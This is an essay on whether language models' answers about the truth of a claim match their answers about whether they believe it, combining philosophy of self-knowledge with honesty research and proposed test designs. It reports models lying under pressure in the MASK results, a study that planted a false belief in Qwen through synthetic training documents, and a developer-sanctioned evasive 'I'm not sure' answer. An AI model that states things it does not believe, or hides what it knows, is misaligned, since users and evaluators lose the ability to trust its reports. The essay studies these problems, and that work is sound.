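# Do language models say they believe what they say is true?

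## Two questions about one claim

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and generate replies to what users type. Most users ask them about the world, but a user can also ask a model about itself, including what it believes. A *world-directed question* is about the subject matter, such as "Is it true that people use only 10% of their brains?" A *self-directed question* is about the model, such as "Do you believe that people use only 10% of their brains?" Researchers who want to know what a model believes can ask either question, and the model's answers may differ.

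The claim about the brain is false, but many people accept it. *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) reports an online survey of Americans. Of 3,045 members of the general public, 36% marked the claim true, as did 33% of 598 educators and 14% of 234 people who had taken many neuroscience courses. The respondents were not a random sample, since they volunteered on a science website and all had at least some college education. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* describes a Brazilian survey in which 59% of college graduates accepted the claim.

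The American volunteers only marked statements true or false. Nobody asked them what they believed, but Macdonald and colleagues describe the results as beliefs, and few readers would object. People ordinarily decide whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, which philosophers call *transparency*. It is an open question whether a language model's answers about what is true also show what it believes.

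Suppose a model answers "No, that is a myth" to the world-directed question. To the self-directed one it might answer "No", or "Yes", or "As an AI, I don't have beliefs". Four things can now come apart:

- whether people really use only 10% of their brains
- whether the model says that they do
- whether the model says that it believes they do
- what its choices and internal states suggest.

One such choice would be whether the model recommends a course that promises to unlock the other 90%. Researchers can partly read internal states with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model.

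### From prompt to answer

A model works on *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a word. It turns the prompt's tokens into long lists of numbers and transforms these in many successive layers. The *weights*, values fixed during training, determine each transformation. The intermediate results are the model's *activations*, which researchers usually mean when they refer to its internal states. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. A separate rule then picks one, either by always taking the most probable token or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

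In a hypothetical example, a model asked the question about the brain gives "No" a probability of 0.70, "Yes" 0.10, and other openings the remaining 0.20. If the rule always takes the top token, the answer is "No" every time. If the rule draws at random according to these probabilities, about one answer in ten begins with "Yes", even though the model and prompt are the same. The *token probability*, meaning the probability that the model assigns to a particular next piece of text, therefore holds more information than a single printed answer.

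It is still not a degree of belief. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and it attaches to a whole proposition, whereas a token probability concerns which word comes next. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way from one to the other. They ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and define

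credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

If we count only "Yes" and "No", the model's credence in the brain claim is 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125, using the figures above. Dividing by 0.80 keeps evasive replies from lowering the credence for reasons unrelated to belief.

Their question is about the world, and they deliberately exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p". They suggest reading that reply as both a statement of p, which is an assent, and a comment on the speaker's state, which may or may not fit the credence in p. They also restrict the definition to what a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

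*Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are true. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a well-calibrated model can still be badly wrong about a particular subject, such as brains.

### What post-training adds

In the initial stage, *pre-training*, a model learns only to predict the next token. The resulting model can continue a physics lecture or a horoscope in the matching style. *Post-training* is further training that gives the model its manner as an assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, list the usual methods: curated example conversations, reinforcement learning guided by human ratings of replies, and training against a written specification of good conduct. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection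 Model*, describe the result as a refined version of one character, the Assistant, among the many that the model learned to simulate in pre-training. Post-training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, as Lin stresses, so it is not a filter added to an unchanged model.

This process affects both kinds of answer, but probably not equally. Plenty of pre-training text discusses the brain, but hardly any can describe the new model, so the model's statements about itself have to draw on post-training, or on what people and fictional machines have said about themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its model Claude to have, accepts that the company inevitably shapes Claude's self-perception. The company wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes, with exactly as much confidence as it has, but allows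 that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports match what happens inside it. Both "As an AI, I don't have beliefs" and "I firmly believe" may therefore be trained phrases.

The character is also only loosely fixed. In the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, coding and how-to requests kept the model in its Assistant role, while pressure to reflect on its own workings reliably moved it away from that role. A plain "Do you believe this?" is a much milder request, so the finding is a reason to be careful when asking a model about itself, but not evidence against asking.

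### What "belief" means here

Here, a *belief* is a state that guides answers and choices across many situations. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty in language models, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. It will name Paris when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveler asks the way to the French capital. Likewise, a model that believes the brain claim is false should mark it false in a quiz, correct it in a pupil's essay and advise against the course about the other 90%. When a model's answers to repeated and related questions conflict, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief on the matter.

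A quick argument for ascribing beliefs to models is that they know Paris is the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it. Hofweber and colleagues think this is too simple, since a hunter can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing. They distinguish beliefs by their standard of correctness. A false belief is defective, while there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. On this account, a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of matching its training text, true or not, so its states are not beliefs even if they represent the world. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new task and turn them into beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues concede the difficulty that human raters reward what they think is true. If a third of the raters accepted the brain myth, some of the reward would go to answers that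 repeat it.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) argue from behavior instead. They start from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. They took 500 cases each from medicine, a game of hidden roles and social science, and made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision. One number per case, inferred from some of the responses, predicted the rest well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. This is good evidence that capable models have something that plays the role of a belief on yes-or-no questions.

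Smolin and Wilder themselves list studies that cast doubt on whether models have beliefs. In these studies, models chose differently when the same problem was reworded, acted against their stated beliefs, or gave probabilities that broke the rules of probability. They reply that people do all of this too. That is fair, but it makes belief a matter of degree, and a model may have a firm belief about Paris but no real belief about an obscure battle.

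It is also unclear whose belief an answer expresses. If Marks and colleagues are right, a user talks with a character that the network produces, and the network can produce others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines the difference between a model that merely plays a role and one that has come to embody it. Lin warns against treating fluent style as evidence of any beliefs at all. This warning applies most strongly to a model's answers about itself, since the human writing used to train any such system will contain many instances of "I believe".

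### False answers, insincere answers and mistaken self-reports

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that people tend to merge when they talk about honesty. A system is *truthful* if whatever it states is true, *honest* if it believes whatever it states, and *undeluded* if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, so whenever a system states something false, either it doesn't believe the statement or its belief is false. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides untruthful answers in much the same way, into capability failures and dishonesty.

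That division handles made-up answers awkwardly. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a commonly used model gets an ordinary trivia question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. Under Evans and colleagues' definition, such an answer is dishonest because the model states something it does not believe, even though it has no contrary belief to hide. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a belief that the model holds consistently, which excludes such answers.

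An *insincere* answer contradicts what the model believes but invites the listener to accept the answer as true. Anthropic's document excludes performative assertions, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view, so a model that writes a persuasive essay defending the brain myth at a user's request has not lied.

A *mistaken self-report* is a different kind of error. Whether "I believe that people use only 10% of their brains" is true depends on whether the speaker believes it, not on how much of their brains people use. A model can get this wrong without intending to mislead, just as it can get a date wrong. The table shows how the cases would look for the brain claim, which is false in all of them.

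| Case | "Is it true?" | "Do you believe it?" | Other answers and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and sincere | No | No | Treat the claim as false |
| Inaccurate but sincere | Yes | Yes | Treat the claim as true |
| Insincere | Yes | Yes | Treat the claim as false |
| Mistaken self-report | No | Yes | Treat the claim as false |

The sincere error and the lie produce the same pair of answers, so only the last column distinguishes them. A mismatch between the answers also proves little by itself, because the model could be lying about itself when it answers "Yes" in the bottom row.

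Anyone who tests a model for honesty has to know which of these failures the test detects. Many tests that developers have presented as measures of honesty compare answers with the facts, so they measure knowledge instead. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure to lie (a rank correlation of −0.60). A tester who took accuracy for honesty would have concluded that more computing power makes models more honest, which the results under pressure do not support. The failures also need different remedies, because better information may correct a false belief but does nothing for a model that already knows the answer and says otherwise.

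Testing honesty directly requires independent evidence of what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no workable definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. A model's actions can supply part of the missing evidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a test that compares models' choices with their stated probabilities. If the choices track the true outcome more closely than those probabilities can account for, the models must "know more than they say".

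Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, because an evaluator can check truthfulness against the world without a theory of machine belief. They also see a danger in rewarding honesty alone, since a system that gains from a falsehood can pass the check by coming to believe it. Their proposal works well for a model's answers about the world. Its answers about itself are harder to evaluate because they have to be checked against the model. Without reliable tools for looking inside it, the evaluator has to use indirect evidence, such as whether the model's actions fit the belief it claims. Evans and colleagues also want to prevent users from misunderstanding statements of belief. When a system says "I think the sun is bright today", a user may take this as a trustworthy report about the weather while an evaluator scores it as a remark about the system. If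 users cannot learn to tell the two apart, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could score the sentence as a claim about the sun, unless the system has clearly disavowed that reading.

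## Answering "do you believe it?" by looking at the world

Philosophers disagree about how people answer questions about their own beliefs. On the traditional view, they introspect, or look inward at their own minds. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans (not the Evans of *Truthful AI*) proposed that they look outward at the world. He imagines being asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war. To answer, he says, he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would if asked whether there will be one. He would consider alliances, weapons and quarrels between states, and nothing about himself.

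Evans then generalizes to any claim p. A person can say whether they believe that p by using whatever procedure they have for finding out whether p. Evans thinks that anyone who does this necessarily learns something about their own mind, and that even a determined sceptic will find no gap to attack. He does not use the word "transparency" in the passage. Andreotta and Winokur, in *Thinking Through Transparency*, trace it to a 1969 book by Roy Edgley. The image is of looking through a belief, as through a window, at whatever the belief is about.

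The word "must" is too strong. In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) remembers telling a friend this morning that she feared a world war was near. That memory could justify her in saying she believes one is coming, without any fresh thought about politics. In *Eyes Directed Outwards*, Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) point out that someone can truthfully answer "I have never thought about it" without considering the world at all. They also suspect that the example seems compelling partly because "Do you think there will be a war?" is usually a way of asking about war. These problems don't affect the weaker claim that a speaker *can* answer the question by settling the one about the world, even when the question really is about the speaker's mind.

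This is still puzzling. An observer who wanted to know whether Evans expected a war would listen to him and watch what he did, and would learn nothing from troop movements. Yet Evans can apparently find out by looking at the troop movements himself. Edward Mark notes in *Looking Without to See Within*, an overview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that Evans says very little about why this should give him knowledge of his own mind. An explanation has to cover why people seem to know their own beliefs more securely than they know other people's, and why they seem to have a way of finding them out that works only in their own case.

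### Moran: making up one's mind

Richard Moran explains this in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) by arguing that what people believe is normally up to them. He distinguishes theoretical questions, which are answered by finding something out, from deliberative questions, which are answered by making a decision. Mark illustrates the difference with dinner. A guest at a dinner party who wonders what she will eat has to find out what the host is cooking, while a diner with a familiar menu in front of her can answer the same question only by deciding.

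Moran argues that a rational person ordinarily treats "Do I believe that p?" as a deliberative question about what to believe, even though it looks like a theoretical question about their psychology. Deciding what to believe about p means asking whether p is true, so the person weighs the reasons for and against p. If that weighing determines what they believe, its result also answers the question about their mind. In Moran's view, someone who could learn their own beliefs only by gathering evidence about themselves would be estranged from those beliefs and less than fully rational.

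Critics asked why an answer reached in this way should count as knowledge. Moran replied that nobody can deliberate without assuming that their reasons will settle what they believe, and that people are entitled to this assumption. It allows them to move from "the reasons favor p" to "I believe that p". Antonia Peacocke objects, in *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, that deliberation often fails to settle what people believe, as Moran admits. Whenever it fails, the deliberator reports a belief that they do not have, and a friend who has watched them closely may know better. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain why people are the best authorities on their own beliefs.

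Alex Byrne, the other main defender of transparency, thinks that Moran relied on too narrow a range of examples. In 2011 Byrne might have had to weigh the evidence before saying whether he believed that Obama would be re-elected, but he could say that he believed Obama was born in Hawaii just by remembering it.

### Byrne: an inference from world to mind

Byrne's own account covers recall and deliberation alike. He states it as a rule, which he calls BEL:

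If p, believe that you believe that p.

A person follows the rule when they recognize that p and, for that reason, come to believe that they believe it. Byrne and Boyle (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, take opposite sides on this proposal. In his half of the exchange, Byrne writes the step as an argument with one premise:

p  
Therefore, I believe that p.

Inferring "I believe this claim" from the claim itself is a terrible argument, and Matthew Boyle calls the inference "mad". It is invalid because the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. For example, there are countless truths about distant planets that nobody believes. It is also inductively weak, because the truth of a claim is hardly any evidence that a particular person believes it.

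Byrne replies that nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it, so anyone who infers "I believe that p" from p is right. The premise doesn't need to be true or even reasonable. Byrne borrows the example of a man who believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so. If he reasons "I will meet a beautiful stranger, so I believe that I will", he is right about his belief even if there is no stranger. Byrne calls the pattern *strongly self-verifying*. He adds that beliefs formed this way are typically *safe*, meaning that they could not easily have been false.

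This explains both special features of self-knowledge. The inference is reliable only when people apply it to themselves, since "p, so André believes that p" often leads to error. It also uses the same abilities people use to learn about the world, so it requires no special faculty for detecting mental states.

The same guarantee does not extend to knowledge. A person might also infer "I know that p" from "p", but people believe many things they do not know, and in those cases the conclusion is false. Looking at the world is therefore a safer way to answer "Do you believe it?" than "Do you know it?"

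Byrne concedes that safety does not prove that the self-ascription is knowledge, but he argues that people evidently do form beliefs about their beliefs in this way, and that the method deserves trust until someone shows what is wrong with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), revised in November 2026, Boyle objects that the step would not seem reasonable to the person taking it. The encyclopedia also cites Markos Valaris, who observes that real inferences work under a supposition and this one does not. If we suppose that it is snowing in Oslo, we may infer that the roads there are slippery, but not that anyone in particular believes it is snowing.

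Conlan and colleagues doubt that anyone follows the rule. The star Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it does not. Whichever is true, BEL directs everyone to believe that they believe it, and nobody feels at fault for failing to. If the rule applied only when a person had concluded that p, the person would have to know what they had concluded, which is the kind of self-knowledge the rule was meant to explain. Conlan and colleagues also consider saying that people simply pass from one thought to the other, without calling this an inference. This would keep the guarantee of truth, but they argue that it would bring back the special mechanism that Byrne wanted to avoid. Peacocke and Boyle go further and deny that there is a step between two thoughts. For Peacocke, a single mental act can be both the judgment that p and the self-ascription of the belief.

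These disputes are about whether the self-ascription is rational and counts as knowledge. They leave largely intact Byrne's main observation that a person who judges that p and adds "I believe that p" is very likely to be right about having that belief at that moment. That observation is more useful to someone who only wants to learn what a speaker believes.

### When the question creates the belief

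Gertler's objection concerns the phrase "at that moment". Someone indoors with no opinion about the weather is asked "Do you believe that it is raining?", looks out of the window, sees rain and answers "Yes". The answer is true when given, but the person did not have that belief when asked and formed it by following the rule.

She compares this with a rule for learning whether one's toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them and, if that works, believe that they are wiggling. This rule also produces true beliefs, but it can't show whether the toes were wiggling when the question was asked. She argues that a person who follows BEL similarly treats a question about their belief as an invitation to form a judgment.

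Thinking about reasons can also change an existing opinion. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft studied people's feelings about their romantic partners. They found that people who reflect on why they feel as they do tend to cite reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, and often shift their attitude to fit them. Gertler adapts this into the story of Lucy, who has long believed she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks what she believes about their future, his poor finances happen to be on her mind, and she says she doubts they will ever marry. Wilson and Kraft measured feelings, but Gertler's extension to beliefs is a natural one.

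A defender of transparency could require people to use only the information they already have. Gertler agrees that this often works. Few adults have considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they can tell what they believe by briefly thinking about the moon. She denies that this still counts as transparency. People usually find out whether it is raining by looking outside, which the restriction forbids. To follow it, they have to separate stored information from new information, and she counts that as looking inward. The dispute here is partly about words, since both sides agree that the person is thinking about bicycles and the moon, not about their own beliefs.

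Byrne replies that he never claimed an investigation now could reveal what someone believed earlier. Ordinarily, the person has already made up their mind, so they recall the fact and infer that they believe it. This works for birthplaces and capital cities, but Conlan and colleagues think it fits other cases badly, such as an obsessive conviction that a third world war is coming. A man with this conviction may say he is considering whether there will be a war, but he is really consulting an opinion he formed long ago, without any inquiry whose result he could remember.

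The encyclopedia also offers the reply that defenders of transparency may only want to describe some first-person method that yields knowledge, including knowledge of newly formed beliefs. It still treats the objection as exposing a possible limitation, because the method does not distinguish a new judgment from an old belief. Gertler co-wrote the entry, so this is not an independent verdict, but the point seems right. An answer reached by looking at the world is good evidence of what a person believes after answering, but weaker evidence of what they believed before, especially on subjects they had never considered or were torn about.

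### Beliefs that show only in conduct

In another of Gertler's cases, the method fails to detect an old, firm belief. Nick grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. As an adult he knows the evidence against this and calls it superstition, but whenever he spills salt he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he spills some on purpose and skips the ritual.

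If someone asks Nick whether he believes that spilling salt brings bad luck, and he answers by considering whether it does, he will say "No". Gertler thinks that he does believe it, because he has the fears of a believer and acts like one. Nick could discover this belief by imagining salt falling from his hand and noticing his dread, without considering whether spilled salt is dangerous.

One reply is that Nick's attitude is not a belief. The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word *alief* for fears and habits that persist against a person's judgment. Gertler regards her disagreement with Gendler as mostly verbal. She argues that ordinary people constantly keep beliefs after learning that the basis for them was bad, a tendency psychologists call belief perseverance. Byrne suggested to her instead that Nick believes spilling salt is harmless, and that the method correctly reveals this.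 Gertler accepts that he may believe it, but says he would then hold two contradictory beliefs and the method would find only one of them.

If a belief has to guide both answers and choices, Nick has no clear belief either way. Mark concludes that transparency works if beliefs are commitments, meaning what a person is prepared to stand behind as true, but not at all if they are dispositions to act and feel. The difference doesn't matter when a person's commitments and dispositions match, as they usually do for plain facts such as the capital of Denmark.

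### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." The sentence does not contradict itself, since it could be raining without the speaker believing it. The same thought is unremarkable in the past tense ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it") or about somebody else ("It is raining, but she doesn't believe it").

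A common explanation is that assertion expresses belief. Someone who sincerely says "It is raining" presents themselves as believing it, although the words are only about the weather. In the second half of Moore's sentence, the speaker then denies having the belief they expressed by asserting the first half. Another explanation is that "I believe that p" is often just a way of asserting p. The variant "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't" then amounts to "It is raining and it isn't". This explanation helps less with Moore's original sentence, in which the speaker denies having one belief without stating another.

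Transparency would explain why people hardly ever arrive at such a sentence. Someone who has just judged that it is raining, and who answers the question about their belief by considering the rain, will say that they believe it. Peacocke counts this fit with Moore's observation among the view's attractions. Rival theories also use the paradox, so the fit is not decisive. Sydney Shoemaker imagined a *self-blind* person, who is rational and understands what belief is but cannot know their own beliefs in the first-person way. He argued that such a person would make Moore's irrational judgment, and concluded that no rational person could be self-blind. Nico Silins uses the paradox to argue that a conscious judgment that p justifies the claim to believe it, and Gregory replies that Silins cannot use this strategy.

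On Gertler's account, Nick could reasonably say "Spilling salt does not bring bad luck, but I believe that it does," an awkward consequence that she accepts. The first half gives his present judgment, and the second describes a lasting disposition that he has not managed to get rid of. People say similar things in therapy, often as a first step toward changing. Nishi Shah and David Velleman hold that such a train of thought is possible but irrational, while Gertler says only that it falls short of ideal rationality. If she is right, Moore's sentence is absurd when both halves concern the same judgment at the same time, but can otherwise make sense.

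### What transparency predicts

Suppose that a speaker answers "Do you believe that p?" by considering whether p. They will say "Yes" to both the world-directed question "Is p true?" and the self-directed question "Do you believe that p?" if they judge that p is true, and "No" to both if they judge that it is false. If they are undecided, they should answer "I don't know" to the first question and "No, I have no view" to the second. Byrne notes this exception and has a separate rule for it, which is that people in a poor position to judge whether p should believe that they do not believe p. For example, a person in London who has heard nothing about the weather in New Delhi can say at once that they have no belief about whether it is raining there.

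Apart from such cases, the two answers should agree, even when both are false or the speaker's behavior suggests a different belief. Nick would answer "No" to both questions and still reach for the salt. A speaker who gives different answers has either changed their mind between the questions or used some other method to answer one of them, as Nick does when he imagines the falling salt.

Agreement of this kind only requires the speaker to judge whether p and to use the word "believe" correctly. The speaker does not have to inspect their own mind, so the agreement is not evidence of *privileged access*, meaning information about one's own states that an outsider could not get from the same inputs. An outsider who knew that the speaker followed this procedure could usually predict the answer about belief after hearing only the answer about the world.

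## Putting both questions to the same model

People who answer differently when asked whether a claim is true and whether they believe it may have changed their minds between the two questions. Researchers can easily rule this out with a language model by asking each question in a separate conversation. For example, they can ask "Is it true that people use only 10% of their brains?" in one conversation and "Do you believe that people use only 10% of their brains?" in a new one. The model's weights are the same in both conversations, and the second doesn't include anything from the first.

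Asking both questions in one conversation would spoil the test, because the model's first reply would become part of the text it continues. After "No, that is a myth", another "No" is by far the most natural continuation, so agreement between the two answers would show only that the model stays consistent with its first reply.

A full test would need several hundred claims, some true and some false, some familiar and some obscure. The two questions about each claim should differ only in their opening words. The researcher should turn off memory between conversations and use the same *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's first message) throughout. The researcher should either read the token probabilities or ask each question many times. A brief search in December 2026 found no published test of this kind on a model's own beliefs.

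### A model trained on reports of its own error

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note posted online, comes closest to putting both questions to the same model. The experimenters wanted to know whether Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, merely predicts what a character called Qwen would say, including its mistakes. They generated about 20,000 artificial documents describing a false belief that Qwen supposedly holds. In one version, Qwen believes that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase works without lipoic acid, which it actually needs. They trained the model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages, but never showed it an example of Qwen making the mistake.

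They then asked 16 questions, four times each. Eight were about Qwen's supposed error and eight were about the enzyme itself. Another language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the relevant belief.

After the training, the model attributed the error to Qwen under every system prompt, but the prompt affected how often it made the error itself. It endorsed the false claim more often when told it was Qwen than when told it was Claude, and most often when asked to play Qwen. It was much less likely to adopt errors that could hurt a user, such as one about the conditions in which toxic nickel carbonyl forms. When the experimenters put the documents into the conversation instead of training on them, the model still attributed the error to Qwen but did not make it.

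A model's reports about "Qwen's" beliefs can therefore come from text about Qwen, without the model reassessing the claim itself. Some of the experimenters' hand-picked examples resemble Moore's paradox spread over two conversations. In one conversation, the model was told that it was Qwen and asserted that the enzyme needs no lipoic acid. In another, it was again told that it was Qwen, and it named the Qwen family when asked which AI model gets this enzyme wrong.

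This is still not the direct test, because most of the questions about belief were in the third person, and the few that addressed the model as "you" asked which errors it was known for. The training documents also contained the mismatch already, since they said both that Qwen held the belief and that it was false. A model without such training might never produce the mismatch.

### Looking past the disclaimer

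In a direct test, a model might often answer the self-directed question with "As an AI, I don't have beliefs", which is neither a yes nor a no. Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of credence that already excludes evasive replies, although they apply it only to the question "Is it the case that p?"

Requiring a yes or no would also get rid of the evasions, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that it changes the text that the model has to continue, and they want a method that works on any model as it stands. For practical purposes they suggest an approximation that counts only two words:

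credence in p ≈ P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Suppose that, when asked the world-directed question about some claim, a model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "Yes", 0.06 to "No" and 0.40 to everything else. The credence is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.90. When asked the self-directed question, it assigns 0.09 to "Yes", 0.01 to "No" and 0.90 to everything else, mostly replies that begin "As an AI". The ratio is 0.09 / 0.10, also 0.90. If the program always takes the most probable opening, the user sees "Yes" in one conversation and a disclaimer in the other, even though "Yes" is nine times as probable as "No" in both.

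Applying the ratio to the self-directed question goes beyond what Hofweber and colleagues propose, and the result is less reliable because "Yes" and "No" together receive only a tenth of the probability. If 0.01 moves from "Yes" to "No", the world-directed ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.88, but the self-directed ratio falls to 0.80. Researchers who cannot see the token probabilities have a similar problem. If they ask each question 1,000 times, they can expect about 600 usable answers to the world-directed question and only about 100 to the self-directed one.

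The calculation also assumes that disclaimers replace the same proportion of "Yes" and "No" answers. A model might, for example, answer "Yes" with probability 0.60 and "No" with probability 0.40 if it never gave disclaimers. If post-training replaces half of the "Yes" answers and three-quarters of the "No" answers with disclaimers, the probabilities fall to 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "No". The ratio then rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and someone who saw only the remaining probabilities couldn't detect the distortion.

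Finally, "No" means different things in reply to the two questions. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A sensible speaker who had to answer yes or no could only guess, so the world-directed ratio should be near 0.5. The same speaker can firmly answer "No" to both "Do you believe that the number is even?" and "Do you believe that it is odd?" Both self-directed ratios are then close to 0, although the speaker is neither confused nor insincere.

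Also asking about the opposite claim would expose such cases. The world-directed credences in a claim and its opposite should add up to about 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a standard of rationality that a model may fail to meet, so they leave it out of their definition. If the world-directed pair adds up to 1 and the self-directed pair to only 0.1, the most likely explanation is that the model's "No" means it has no view.

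### How much agreement is a lot?

Suppose that a researcher runs the test on 1,000 claims and records the printed answers. The figures are invented.

| Answers to the two questions | Claims |
|---|---|
| "Yes" to both | 450 |
| "No" to both | 350 |
| "Yes" to one and "No" to the other | 60 |
| "Yes" or "No" to the world-directed question, disclaimer to the self-directed one | 140 |

The model gives a definite answer to both questions for 860 of the 1,000 claims, and its two answers agree for 800 of those, or 93%. If disclaimers count as mismatches, agreement falls to 80% of all claims. The 93% figure is better for judging whether the model contradicts itself, while the 80% figure describes what users would experience. For one claim in five, asking whether the model believes the claim would not give them the answer they got by asking whether it is true.

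Some agreement would occur even if the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If the 60 conflicting pairs divide evenly, each question gets "Yes" for 480 of the 860 claims, or 56%, and "No" for the other 44%. Two unrelated sets of answers in these proportions would match on 0.56² + 0.44², or about 51%, of the claims. The observed match rate is 93%, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.86, which is high.

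The correction matters most when the claims are mostly true or mostly false. Suppose nearly all of 1,000 claims are obviously true, and the model answers "Yes" to both questions for 930 of them. For the other 70, it answers "Yes" to only one question, 35 times for each. Agreement is again 93%, but chance alone would produce slightly more, so kappa is just below 0 and the test shows only that the model usually answers "Yes".

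Kappa barely depends on the direction of the conflicts. If the model had called the claim true and then denied believing it in all 60 conflicts, kappa would still be about 0.86. Sixty conflicts in that direction would suggest a systematic reluctance to claim beliefs, whereas an even split looks more like random variation, so researchers should report the two kinds of conflict separately.

The result also needs a baseline, because a model may change its answer when a question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. The researcher can measure this by asking "Is it true that p?" and "Is it the case that p?" in separate conversations. Suppose the answers to these two world-directed questions agree on 94% of claims. They would then conflict on about 52 of 860 claims, compared with 60 when one of the questions is about belief. A difference of eight could easily be chance, so asking about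 belief would have had little or no effect beyond that of any rewording. The 80% figure is 14 points below the same baseline, almost entirely because of the disclaimers.

For a fair comparison, the researcher should calculate the baseline on the same 860 claims. The 140 claims that drew disclaimers may be more contested, so a model's answers to them would probably change more often under any rewording.

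### What developers tell models about having opinions

Developers' published guidance helps explain where disclaimers come from. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, calls for evidence-based answers to factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" (OpenAI, 2025). For "Do you believe in affirmative action?", one of the approved replies begins "I don't have any opinions on that" and offers to present several perspectives. Another uses the word "believe", in "I believe that it's a complex topic", but takes no side.

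A developer who builds a product on the model can change this by telling it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The approved reply to the same question is then "No", followed by an argument, and the disclaimer becomes a violation. The model's stated belief changes without any change in the evidence about affirmative action.

Explicit instructions can also override the default rule against lying. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company wants to keep secret that its chatbot runs on GPT-4. When a user asks whether it does, one reply OpenAI approves is "I'm not sure", although the answer is in the developer's instructions. A tester would be wrong to take that reply as a report of what the model believes.

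The guidance mostly concerns contested subjects, however the user phrases the question, so it should not be read as forbidding models to claim beliefs. "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" does not mention the model, but the approved answer gives arguments on both sides. Asking whether someone believes *in* affirmative action is also asking whether they support a policy, unlike asking whether they believe *that* the Earth is flat.

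The guidance could still change one answer and not the other if a model generalizes too broadly. Training on such examples teaches a model to answer "Do you believe" with "I don't have any opinions", and it may give that reply even when a "Do you believe" question is about a plain fact. It doesn't learn to answer "Is it true" this way, because the same policy calls for direct answers to factual questions. No experiment described here has tested this explanation, but it would account for the firm answers about the world and the disclaimers about belief in the invented example.

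OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced guidance organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On a plain reading, that favors answering "Do you believe that the Earth is flat?" over giving a disclaimer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

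Anthropic wants Claude to be trustworthy on both kinds of question. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on the company's guidance, quotes a passage on why people must be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". Anthropic uses the guidance in training and says it directly shapes Claude's behavior, but warns that the behavior may not always match it. OpenAI measured its models' compliance with the Model Spec as a whole at 72% for the older GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Published guidance is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about how a model will answer a question about its beliefs, but those hypotheses need to be tested.

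### Explaining a mismatch

If the two answers differ more often than in the baseline, the difference could have many causes other than a gap between what the model holds true and what it reports believing, and each needs a different control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Answers vary at random | Repeat each question in identical words and count how often the answer changes |
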